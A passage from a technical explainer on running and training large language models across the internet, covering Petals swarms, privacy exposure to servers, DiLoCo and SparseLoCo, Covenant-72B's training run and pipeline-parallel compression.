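or about 3.3 tokens per second. Infinitely fast GPUs would raise this to only 5 tokens per second, because the delays alone take 200 milliseconds.

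More bandwidth would help even less, because the messages between machines are small. In a model like Llama 2 70B, the vector sent for one token has 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, or about 16 kilobytes. Sending it takes about 2 milliseconds even on a typical home upload connection of 60 megabits per second. Petals halves the message size by rounding the numbers to 8 bits, but that saves only about a millisecond per hop.

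Bandwidth matters for a long prompt because the client sends all the prompt's tokens at the start. A 2,000-token prompt requires sending about 33 megabytes per hop, which takes 2.6 seconds at 100 megabits per second, or 13 seconds over five hops. Compression and sending the prompt in pieces would shorten this, but a user who submits a long document to a swarm should still expect to wait for the first word of the response.

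### Why more users don't slow it down much

In the five-machine example, each machine works for 20 of every 300 milliseconds and is idle the rest of the time, so fifteen people could in principle share the machines without slowing each other down. The swarm would then produce 50 tokens per second in total, but each person would still get 3.3.

In the 2022 Petals paper, eight clients shared 12 servers with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and each was only about 20 percent slower than a client working alone, so the total output was more than six times as high. A GPU can also process several requests together, which saves time because it reads the weights from its memory only once for all of them. On eight A100s in one place, BLOOM produced 4.2 tokens per second for one request and 101 for 32 requests at once.

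But grouping requests makes the messages larger, so bandwidth becomes a problem again. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* by running Petals on three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. They used a 30-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 requests at a time. Each stage sent 416 kilobytes to the next, which took 58 milliseconds, or 57 percent of the total time. In a data center, the same transfer took 10 milliseconds. The slower of the two internet links carried 76.5 megabits per second, so sending 416 kilobytes took about 45 milliseconds, whereas sending the data for a single request would have taken less than 2 milliseconds.

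Their own system, BloomBee, reduces this delay by dividing the requests into smaller groups. While one group's results travel to the next machine, the GPU works on another group. Each stage then takes only as long as the slower of the two steps, computing or sending. In the three-state test, perfect overlap would have cut the time per stage from about 102 milliseconds to 58. With this and several other improvements, BloomBee achieved up to 1.76 times the throughput of Petals and Helix, another system for splitting models. Chen and colleagues designed it for jobs such as processing large sets of documents, where no one is waiting for each word to appear.

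Speculative decoding can speed up a single conversation. A small model on the user's computer guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts enough guesses to produce three tokens per trip, the five-machine example speeds up from 3.3 to almost 10 tokens per second. But the guesses have to cross the internet, and Chen and colleagues found that sending too many could make generation slower than not guessing at all. BloomBee therefore discards the least promising guesses before sending the rest.

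### Newer systems keep the machines closer together

Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, a system from the company Gradient, criticize Petals for letting each server choose layers without an overall plan. Parallax plans the placement for the whole network. It tries to fit as many complete copies of the model as possible onto the available GPUs while using few machines per copy, and it keeps each copy within one geographic region. It scores each plan as

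k^α / (T + h × r),

where k is the number of copies, T the computing time per token, h the average number of machines per copy and r the delay per hop. The exponent α determines how much extra copies count compared with speed.

Suppose α is 1, T is 100 milliseconds and r is 40 milliseconds. Two large GPUs can hold one copy of a model, and adding four smaller GPUs makes room for a second copy, so each copy uses three machines on average. One copy scores 1/180 and two copies score 2/220, so Parallax would choose two, although some users would get slower answers. When a request arrives, Parallax picks the fastest path through the layers based on measurements that the GPUs update every second or two. Tong and colleagues report 1.58 times the throughput of earlier decentralized systems on average, and 3.6 times at best.

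*Mesh LLM*, from the American payments company Block, runs a model on one machine whenever it fits. Otherwise, it splits the model's layers only among machines with a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Block also cut the number of network round trips per token from 558 to 8, and reports that speculative decoding raised speed on programming tasks by 38 percent. Users can join a public network or start a private one by invitation. A participant in the forum thread *mesh llm distributed ai computing on iroh* warns that splitting a model this way generally performs poorly, and mentions a test by the developer that used two Mac Studios on a local connection.

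Mesh LLM uses a different method for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. It gives every machine the shared parts of the model, the most important experts and some of the others. Each machine can then answer by itself, with no traffic between machines during generation. This probably lowers output quality somewhat, since a request can't use the experts that its machine lacks.

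Other projects don't rely on distant volunteers. Exo links assorted consumer devices that people already have, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) splits models across office PCs that have Intel's built-in graphics chips.

*OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented service in regular use, a network that connects institutions and routes researchers' requests to several computing clusters in different places. Over 22 months it served more than 13 million requests, or roughly 20,000 a day, from over 1,000 researchers using 142 models. The network verifies users' identities and sends requests only to trusted machines. Its record shows that scattered hardware can provide a dependable service, but because the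 machines are trusted, it is little evidence of how well strangers' home computers would perform.

### Is the public Petals swarm still running?

The public swarm worked in its early days. In the blog post *2nd January 2023*, Willison (2023) reported using BLOOM through it from a Google Colab notebook, after downloading 8 gigabytes of the model. The Petals home page later advertised speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B, according to a copy of the page. The chatbot on the project's site ran Falcon at about 2 tokens per second, according to release notes on Ecosyste.ms.

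Development of Petals has since stopped. Its code was last changed on September 7, 2024, and as of October 2026 it had 292 monthly downloads from the main Python package index, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* listing. Ecosyste.ms also lists no changes to the chatbot's code since April 2024. The newest model on the home page is Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

It is unclear how many servers remain, or whether together they still hold a complete model. Old software can keep running without updates, but volunteers have little reason to leave their GPUs on for models that newer, smaller ones outperform. Petals never paid them, and clients could use the swarm without contributing. Borzunov and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested rewarding servers with points.

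The swarm depended on a central health monitor as well as its volunteers. According to Petals' documentation for the monitor, before a server announces that it is online, it checks with the monitor that other computers can reach it. Anyone can run a copy of the monitor, but at least one must stay running.

### What the servers can read

Splitting a model among strangers doesn't keep the prompt private, even though each of them sees only a fragment of the work. The first server can recover the entire prompt because it receives one vector per token, and the table that links vectors to tokens is public along with the rest of the weights. It can also read the answer, because the client sends each new token back through the chain. Encrypting the connection doesn't hide any of this from the machine's owner, just as it doesn't on a rented GPU.

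Servers further along the chain receive vectors that earlier layers have transformed, which makes the text harder to recover but does not reliably protect it. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) showed that a dishonest participant could reconstruct most of the tokens in test prompts from the intermediate results of a 65-billion-parameter model. Earlier methods had recovered less than a quarter of them.

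Current defenses are only partly effective. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, trained a system to remove information about the prompt from the intermediate results while keeping what the model needs. The system reduced the success of attacks by up to 35 percent compared with existing defenses. Removing more information makes the model's answers worse, which limits this approach. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* instead divides the model between a device the user trusts and a single outside server. This involves fewer strangers, but the server still receives intermediate results.

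The simplest remedy is to choose who runs the servers. Petals warns users that other people will process their data and recommends a private swarm for anything sensitive. For example, several research laboratories could pool their GPUs and admit nobody else. Members still have to trust each other, and they lose access to the public's hardware, which was the main reason for an open swarm.

A dishonest server can also return false results. A client can guard against this by sending the same request through two separate chains and comparing the answers, but this doubles the computation. Checks that need less computation are possible but more complicated.

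### When a swarm beats one machine

There is no reason to split a compressed model that fits on one GPU, since running it on one machine avoids the network delay and keeps the text private. A swarm becomes useful when the compressed model is too large for one GPU, and it is then best compared with offloading only the part that doesn't fit.

The estimates below assume 4-bit weights and 32-gigabyte graphics cards with 28 gigabytes free for weights. As in the earlier examples, ordinary memory supplies 32 gigabytes per second, and each machine in the swarm adds 60 milliseconds. The single computer needs enough ordinary memory to hold the weights that don't fit on its graphics card. All the models use every weight for every token.

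| Model size | Weights at 4 bits | One GPU with offloading | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 4.2 tokens per second | 8.3 (2 machines) |
| 176 billion | 88 GB | 0.5 | 4.2 (4 machines) |
| 405 billion | 203 GB | 0.2 | 2.1 (8 machines) |

The swarm's advantage grows from twofold to more than tenfold as the model gets larger. But these figures assume cards with 32 gigabytes of memory, which few volunteers own. With 8-gigabyte cards, the largest model would need about 29 machines and run at around 0.6 tokens per second.

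Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the case for using a swarm. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, a computer with enough ordinary memory for the whole model would have to copy at most 18.5 gigabytes per token, which allows about 1.7 tokens per second. A swarm would need 12 machines, and network delays alone would limit it to about 2 tokens per second.

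Users can also choose a smaller model. BLOOM needed a swarm in 2022 because of its size, but a recent small model that runs quickly on one GPU may well give better answers. People who do need a large model can rent a data-center GPU for a few dollars an hour, and its owner is then the only stranger who could read the text.

A public swarm therefore makes most sense for people who need a specific very large model, can't or won't pay for a machine that can hold it, and don't mind slow answers or strangers reading their prompts. A private swarm is easier to justify, especially for a laboratory or group of friends whose GPUs are close together and would otherwise sit idle.

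## Training when every participant holds the whole model

Training a model over the internet requires far more communication than running one. In the Petals examples, a machine sent about 16 kilobytes per token, while a machine in ordinary data parallelism must send a whole gradient after every step.

Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years. The original run processed 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so it needed about 235,000 updates, and each would take eight days to exchange over home connections. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters.

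Developers have reduced the amount of data that nodes exchange by letting each node train for longer before it contacts the others and by compressing what it sends.

### DiLoCo: synchronizing less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in 2023. It builds on the same idea as federated learning, in which phones train locally and share only the result. One round works as follows:

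1. All nodes start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each node trains its own copy on different text for a fixed number of steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result is its pseudo-gradient, Δ, the total change it has made during the round.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and calculate the average, Δ̄.
5. Every node goes back to the old weights and applies the same update to them, called the outer step.

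The outer step uses momentum, a running total m of earlier updates that keeps the model moving in a consistent direction:

m(new) = βm + Δ̄

θ(new) = θ − α(Δ̄ + βm(new))

Here α sets the size of the update and β sets how much of the earlier total carries over.

According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo can use up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. That would cut the 5,000 years to ten, which is still far too long.

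Averaging copies trained separately gives a different result from training a single copy, and the result generally gets worse as more nodes take part. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, with up to eight nodes that synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows how DiLoCo's final loss, or prediction error, differed from that of ordinary data parallelism. A minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

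| Model size | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty was smaller for larger models, but with four nodes it stopped shrinking between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues predicted the 10-billion-parameter model's settings from smaller models instead of tuning them, so better settings might have reduced that model's penalty.

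Loss falls so slowly with additional training that closing a 1 percent gap takes substantially more compute. Epoch AI calculated from these results that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It also estimated that a network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a data center to train an equally good model, an extrapolation that assumes every further eightfold increase in nodes has the same effect.

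The estimate is sensitive to the method. Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results,

L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of nodes. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when developers increase the training data in proportion to the model, the formula implies a 1.6-fold loss at eight nodes but almost a ninefold loss at 10,000. No experiment in the study came anywhere near that many.

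### SparseLoCo: sending less each time

Between rounds, DiLoCo nodes still have to send one number per weight. Quantization rounds these numbers so that each takes fewer bits, and sparsification leaves most of them out.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) combines both in a method called SparseLoCo, tested mostly on a model with 512 million parameters. Rounding to 2 bits, which allows only four values, gave the same loss as using 32 bits, but rounding to 1 bit ruined the training. Sparsification worked much better when nodes sent their largest changes. Sending the largest 1.56 percent gave a final loss of 2.74, compared with 3.05 for a random 1.56 percent.

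Discarding the other 98 percent would waste most of the training, so each node keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes. This is called error feedback. SparseLoCo repeats four calculations:

1. Δ = θ − θ′. After its inner steps, the node subtracts its new weights θ′ from the shared weights θ.
2. s = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ)). The node adds the leftovers e from earlier rounds to the new changes, after shrinking the leftovers slightly by a factor β. It selects the k largest values, rounds them (Q) and sends them as its message s.
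3. e(new) = βe + Δ − s. Whatever the node did not send, including rounding errors, becomes the new leftovers.
4. θ(new) = θ − α × (average of all the messages). Every node applies this same update.

Suppose a node sends only values above 1, and training changes one weight by 0.4 in every round. With β at 0.95, the weight's accumulated change is 0.4 in the first round, 0.78 in the second and 1.14 in the third, when the node sends it. The node therefore eventually sends small changes that persist, without using bandwidth on those that cancel out.

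SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues found that combining DiLoCo's momentum with heavy sparsification worked badly, possibly because momentum kept repeating the few large changes that the nodes sent. The unsent changes that each node keeps seem to have a similar effect to momentum, since they also accumulate over many rounds.

The next table compares the methods on the 512-million-parameter model, which eight nodes trained on 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronized every 15 steps. DeMo, from the company Nous Research, sends sparse messages after every step. The totals are calculated from the other columns.

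| Method | Size of each message | Number of exchanges | Total sent per node | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

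With the better setting, SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending about 1/900 of the data. But with 32 nodes synchronizing every 50 steps, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.88 and DiLoCo's was 2.93, both well above the 2.69 of ordinary training. SparseLoCo can also do worse than DiLoCo if it sends too little data.

Another variant, Streaming DiLoCo, synchronizes different parts of the model at different times while training continues, so nodes spend less time waiting and their connections don't have to carry everything at once. Sarfi and colleagues combined this with SparseLoCo on a model with about a billion parameters and cut peak traffic to a third without increasing the loss.

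### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model released in late 2024, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 approved nodes took part, each with eight H100s. They trained for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent about 8.3 minutes exchanging 8-bit pseudo-gradients, so they were computing 82 percent of the time. Epoch AI rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. By that measure, training over the internet wasted little compute, but the model was weak for its size.

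Nous Research then trained the larger Consilience 40B on its Psyche network, which coordinates participants through programs on the Solana blockchain. The nodes used DeMo and processed 1.2 trillion tokens. According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, this was the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time and verified that training at this scale works over internet connections.

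Lidin and colleagues tested the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the first run. It scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests, despite using almost five times the compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it got 24.2 percent, which is no better than guessing. The poor scores may be due to the training data or other settings rather than to training over the internet. Nous Research announced that it was moving "from provability to performance". It planned to run smaller experiments to find a better mix of data, and to further train a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

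### How Covenant-72B trained

The start-up Covenant AI began training a 72-billion-parameter model with SparseLoCo on September 12, 2025. Participants needed no approval to join, and Covenant AI used Bittensor to register and pay them. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* covers the company's later departure from Bittensor.

In each round, every node had 20 minutes to train its copy of the model for 30 steps, which covered about 11.8 million tokens. It then uploaded its compressed pseudo-gradient to online storage. A scoring system called Gauntlet selected up to 20 of these contributions, and all the nodes downloaded them and made the same update. At about 21 minutes per round, the 6,190 rounds would have taken three months without interruptions.

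An average of 24.4 nodes submitted work each round, and Gauntlet accepted work from 16.9 of them. With this surplus, another node could quickly replace one that left. If each contributing node had the expected eight B200s, about 135 GPUs were producing accepted work at any one time.

At least 70 different accounts contributed over the whole run, but the number of separate people or companies may have been higher or lower. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants because an account can change hands without the blockchain data showing it. However, one participant can also own several accounts.

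The run was open to newcomers, but it still needed a team to manage it. Fewer nodes took part than the developers had planned for, so they had to extend the schedule. To do this, they held the inner learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, constant for 13,500 steps instead of gradually lowering it. When progress later stalled, they reduced the size of the outer updates by about a third. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, also describes problems with validators, the participants that score others' work. Some ran out of memory, which could cause other nodes to fall out of sync.

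The total of 1.1 trillion training tokens is an estimate, because nodes send only their pseudo-gradients and nobody else can directly count the tokens they process. Multiplying the number of rounds by the average number of contributing nodes and the tokens per node gives 1.23 trillion. Covenant AI adjusts its count for failed uploads, which may account for the difference.

Unlike the volunteers in a Petals swarm, every node in this run held the complete model. Any participant could have kept a copy and gone on using it if the project had shut down. Covenant AI eventually published the weights under a permissive license.

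### The communication figures don't add up

The size of each node's message follows from the compression settings. The software divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest values from each block, or 1.56 percent. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to specify its position among the 4,096. A block therefore needed

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits.

Without compression, 4,096 values at 32 bits each would have needed 131,072 bits, 146 times as many as with compression. This matches the compression ratio Lidin and colleagues report. For the model's 72.7 billion parameters, each node had to upload about 2 gigabytes per round.

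Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round in total, and that no node's connection exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. Since the nodes spent 20 minutes of each round computing, this gives a utilization of 94.5 percent. But uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds, more than twice the reported average for all communication. A more compact encoding of the positions would help, but even the theoretical minimum size would take 97 seconds to upload.

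Downloads make the discrepancy much larger. In a full round, each node needed messages from 19 others, about 38 gigabytes in total, which would take ten minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. At the stated connection speed, utilization would have been 62 to 66 percent, depending on whether uploads and downloads overlapped.

The 70-second figure appears to come from a test by Sarfi and colleagues, who measured the communication time of one test node with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 participants. The figure may therefore not describe a typical round of the actual run. But this doesn't explain the discrepancy, because messages for a 70-billion-parameter model would be almost as large with the same compression.

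Neither paper explains this, but "megabits" may be a mistake for megabytes in both, which are eight times as large. The upload would then take 18 seconds and the downloads 76, which is close to the reported time if they overlap. A progress report from Covenant AI during the run also put the communication overhead at 6 percent, which is consistent with 70 seconds for every 20 minutes. If this guess is correct, the utilization figure is about right, but the connections were much faster than stated. A download speed of 4 gigabits per second is realistic for a server in a data center but far faster than most home connections.

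The 94.5 percent also measures only the share of each round's time set aside for computing, not how much of their capacity the GPUs used. Judging by the number of tokens, they ran at about a quarter of a B200's maximum speed for 16-bit calculations.

### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with the earlier internet-trained models and with two models from data centers, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2. LLM360 publishes its models' training data and intermediate checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any fine-tuning for chat. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) and is calculated using the usual assumption of six operations per parameter per token.

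| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
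| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Anyone with the hardware could join the run that trained Covenant-72B. On most tests, it did far better than the earlier models trained over the internet. It beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, using somewhat less compute than K2 and a little over half as much as LLaMA-2-70B.

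These scores don't show that training over the internet preserves quality, because the models were also trained on different data. Most of Covenant-72B's training text came from DCLM, a collection published the year after LLaMA-2, and better data could have hidden losses caused by the compression. The final 1.3 percent of training used specially selected text, including instructions, code and mathematics. This raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, and without it Covenant-72B would have scored below both data-center models on that test.

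The small-scale experiments don't settle the question either. Covenant-72B's nodes sent 1.56 percent of their values every 30 steps. When Sarfi and colleagues tested the same percentage with 16 nodes and a 512-million-parameter model, SparseLoCo did slightly better than DiLoCo with 15 steps between exchanges (a loss of 2.76 against 2.77) but worse with 50 (2.92 against 2.87). The only conclusive test would be training the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in a data center, which Sarfi and colleagues consider impractical because of the cost.

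Covenant AI also made a chat version, which scored higher than K2's on following instructions and lower on grade-school arithmetic problems. The extra training for chat took place outside the network, so these scores are weak evidence of what decentralized training can do.

The data-center models in this comparison are old; Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 449 of the AI research newsletter *ImportAI* that people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Covenant-72B handled at most 2,048 tokens (a few pages' worth of text) at once during pre-training, and its chat version handles 8,192.

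The gap is large even compared with a modest open project. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that the research organization Open Athena started in August 2026 with a team of ten. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion of them for each token. Open Athena planned to train it for about three months on 18 trillion tokens, roughly 16 times as many as Covenant-72B, using roughly five times as much compute. The leading companies' runs are larger still. Clark contrasts Covenant-72B's roughly 160 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands they use.

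### Reinforcement learning: sending text instead of gradients

In all these runs, each node had to send the others updates to a model with billions of weights. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better because most of the nodes only need to send text. Prime Intellect took advantage of this in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2.

The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. A few powerful machines, the trainers, held the current version of the model. Many other nodes downloaded its weights, attempted problems that a program could score, and sent their attempts to the trainers, which used them to improve the model.

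A common way to learn from such attempts is to compare several at the same problem. If three out of eight are correct, the trainers adjust the weights to make those three more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the comparison provides no information, so INTELLECT-2 discarded the group. This meant generating more attempts than the trainers could use. According to Epoch AI, the nodes that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as the trainers.

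The nodes could keep generating with the old version of the model while they waited for a new one. In this kind of training, the old version is often two to five updates behind. A model usually changes only slightly in a few updates, so the old version's attempts remain useful. But the trainers have to recalculate how likely the current model would be to produce each attempt, which takes more computation. Attempts from a version that is too old can also push the model in the wrong direction.

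This works well over slow connections because nodes upload little data and can download a new version of the model while they work with the previous one. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, which a node can download in 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so even a home connection can upload it in a fraction of a second. By comparison, Covenant-72B's nodes each had to upload 2 gigabytes per round.

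The nodes also need less memory because they store the weights but not the gradient or the optimizer state. They need 64 gigabytes plus some working memory, whereas training the same model takes about 512 gigabytes. If a node disappears, the network loses only that node's unfinished attempts, and no other node has to wait for it.

Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 combined the output of more than 800 nodes. Clark's *Import AI 409* counted 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe shortly after the launch. That number may have grown later, but one contributor can run many nodes, so the 800 nodes don't necessarily represent 800 separate people or companies. Prime Intellect used a method called TOPLOC to check that nodes had generated their attempts with the right model.

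Pluralis has since made a similar system work with Macs, as described in *RL Post-Training on Macs*. A trainer saves each new version of the weights in online storage, where the Macs download it and upload their attempts. The Macs never communicate directly or wait for one another, and they don't have to accept incoming connections, which home routers often block.

These systems spread the work of generating attempts across participants, but whoever runs the trainers still updates the weights. They also need a capable model to start from. INTELLECT-2's nodes improved a model that another developer had already trained, whereas Covenant-72B's nodes trained theirs from scratch.

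## Training when each participant holds only a slice

Each participant in Covenant-72B held the whole model and therefore needed a server with eight data-center GPUs. Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement by giving each participant only some of the layers. Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B this way with outside contributors in 2026. Each contributor held four of the model's 32 layers, so a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough.

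The disadvantage is that the machines have to communicate far more often. Covenant-72B's nodes trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, whereas a node with only a slice of the model has to exchange data with others for every piece of text.

Petals has the same problem on a much smaller scale, since it sends one vector for each new token. Training sends the vectors for thousands of tokens at once, then sends back a gradient of the same size. Pluralis-8B processed texts of 4,096 tokens and represented each token with 5,120 numbers. At four bytes per number, the results for one text take up 84 megabytes and need 3.4 seconds to cross a 200-megabit-per-second connection. A typical contributor's GPU needed only about 0.3 seconds to process a text, so without compression it would have been idle more than 90 percent of the time. Over the whole run, each boundary between slices would have carried about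 10 petabytes in each direction.

Methods such as SparseLoCo don't solve this problem. When nodes with full copies of a model compress their updates, the errors partly cancel out in the average. But an error in an intermediate result grows as it passes through the later layers. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tested sending only the largest values, rounding the numbers and using a standard low-rank approximation, but none of these worked at the compression that home connections require.

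### Why wider models suit slow connections

The problem becomes easier as models get wider, that is, as their vectors get longer. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law of distributed training. A layer of width d has roughly 12d² weights and performs about two operations per weight for each token, but it passes on only d numbers. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the computing but only doubles the traffic, so the machine has twice as long to send each number.

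Ryabinin and colleagues measured how busy this kept a data-center GPU on a connection of 500 megabits per second, without compression:

| Width of the model | GPU busy, no added delay | GPU busy, 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (a small language model) | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

The law has limits. Adding slices to make a model deeper does not improve the ratio, and each new slice adds another trip across the internet. Faster GPUs make the problem worse because they finish sooner and then wait for data.

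SWARM, the training system in the same paper, also deals with churn. Several nodes hold the same layers, and work goes to whichever of them is available, with faster nodes receiving more. Every five minutes, nodes can move from the least busy slice to the busiest. In a simulation using 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, the system ran at 96 percent of its best possible speed overall with these moves and 83 percent without them. In the last hour, the figures were 89 percent and 45 percent.

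In the main experiment, a language model was trained for about four weeks on 400 cloud GPUs that the provider could reclaim at any time. It learned about as well as the same model trained on 128 much faster GPUs. However, the model reused each layer 16 times, so the nodes had only a billion weights to keep in agreement. The system ran at 92 percent of its best possible speed with that design, but at only 46 percent with ordinary layers.

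### Compressing the traffic a hundredfold

Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis found a way to compress intermediate results without introducing errors. Their method relies on each transformer layer adding to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. After any number of layers, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added.

Suppose that every layer may only add combinations of the same 51 fixed directions. The sum is then also a combination of those directions, and 51 numbers describe it exactly, even if the vector has 5,120. The sender subtracts the fixed part of the token's starting vector, t, which the receiver can look up for itself, and sends

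z = (x − t)U,

where x is the full vector and the columns of U are the 51 directions. The receiver recovers the full vector by calculating

x = zUᵀ + t.

The same method compresses the gradients on their way back. With these numbers, it reduces the data from 84 megabytes to 0.84 and the transfer time from 3.4 seconds to about 0.03.

Ramasinghe and colleagues call this lossless, but the term applies only to the transfer. The layers have less freedom than those in an ordinary model, which could make the model worse. The counterargument is that parts of ordinary models tend to settle into a small number of directions during training anyway.

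Pluralis's own tests support this. Over connections of 80 megabits per second, a compressed model with 2 billion parameters trained at 592 tokens per second, compared with 603 over data-center connections and 36 without compression. A compressed model with 640 million parameters predicted text slightly better than its uncompressed counterpart after the same amount of training. In the largest test, a model with 8 billion parameters trained as fast on GPUs across North America, Europe and Asia as it did in a single cloud region, but was 13 times slower without compression.

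Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the subspace method substantially reduced accuracy for the same number of training tokens. In their smallest model, quality had already fallen sharply at 16-fold compression. Their alternative learns separate directions for each boundary between slices. These directions differed considerably, which suggests that one shared set is a poor fit. Models trained this way scored within 1 percent of those trained without compression on standard tests. Both Pluralis and Janson's team were promoting their own methods.

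The choice of optimizer may explain part of the disagreement. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer, with Muon, a newer one that learned faster in the paper's tests. AdamW concentrated the model's activity in a few directions, while Muon spread it over many more, which made it harder to compress. Pluralis compared its method with models trained using AdamW, and Janson and colleagues mostly used Muon. The subspace method may therefore match ordinary training only when ordinary training uses the slower optimizer.

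### Node0 and the route of one batch through Agora

Pluralis first combined these ideas in a public run called Node0, which trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 participants with about 1,700 GPUs took part over more than three weeks, many of them on connections below 100 megabits per second. They processed only 36 billion tokens. Nodes with the same layers had to average their gradients before every update, and these exchanges often failed. In some rounds a node reached only a tenth of its peers.

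Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, no longer makes nodes wait for these exchanges. It divides the model into seven stages: a head with six layers, five body stages with four layers each, and a tail with six. One batch travels through them as follows:

1. A trainer, which is a program that holds no weights and needs no GPU, sends a text of 4,096 tokens to a machine in the head. That machine converts the tokens into vectors, runs its layers and returns the compressed result to the trainer.
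2. The trainer sends the result to a machine in the first body stage, waits for the answer and continues through the other four.
3. A machine in the tail runs the last layers, predicts each next token and calculates the error.
4. The trainer then goes through the stages in reverse. It sends each machine the input it saved earlier, together with the gradient from the stage after. The machine repeats its original calculation, works out how its own weights should change, and returns a gradient for the stage before.

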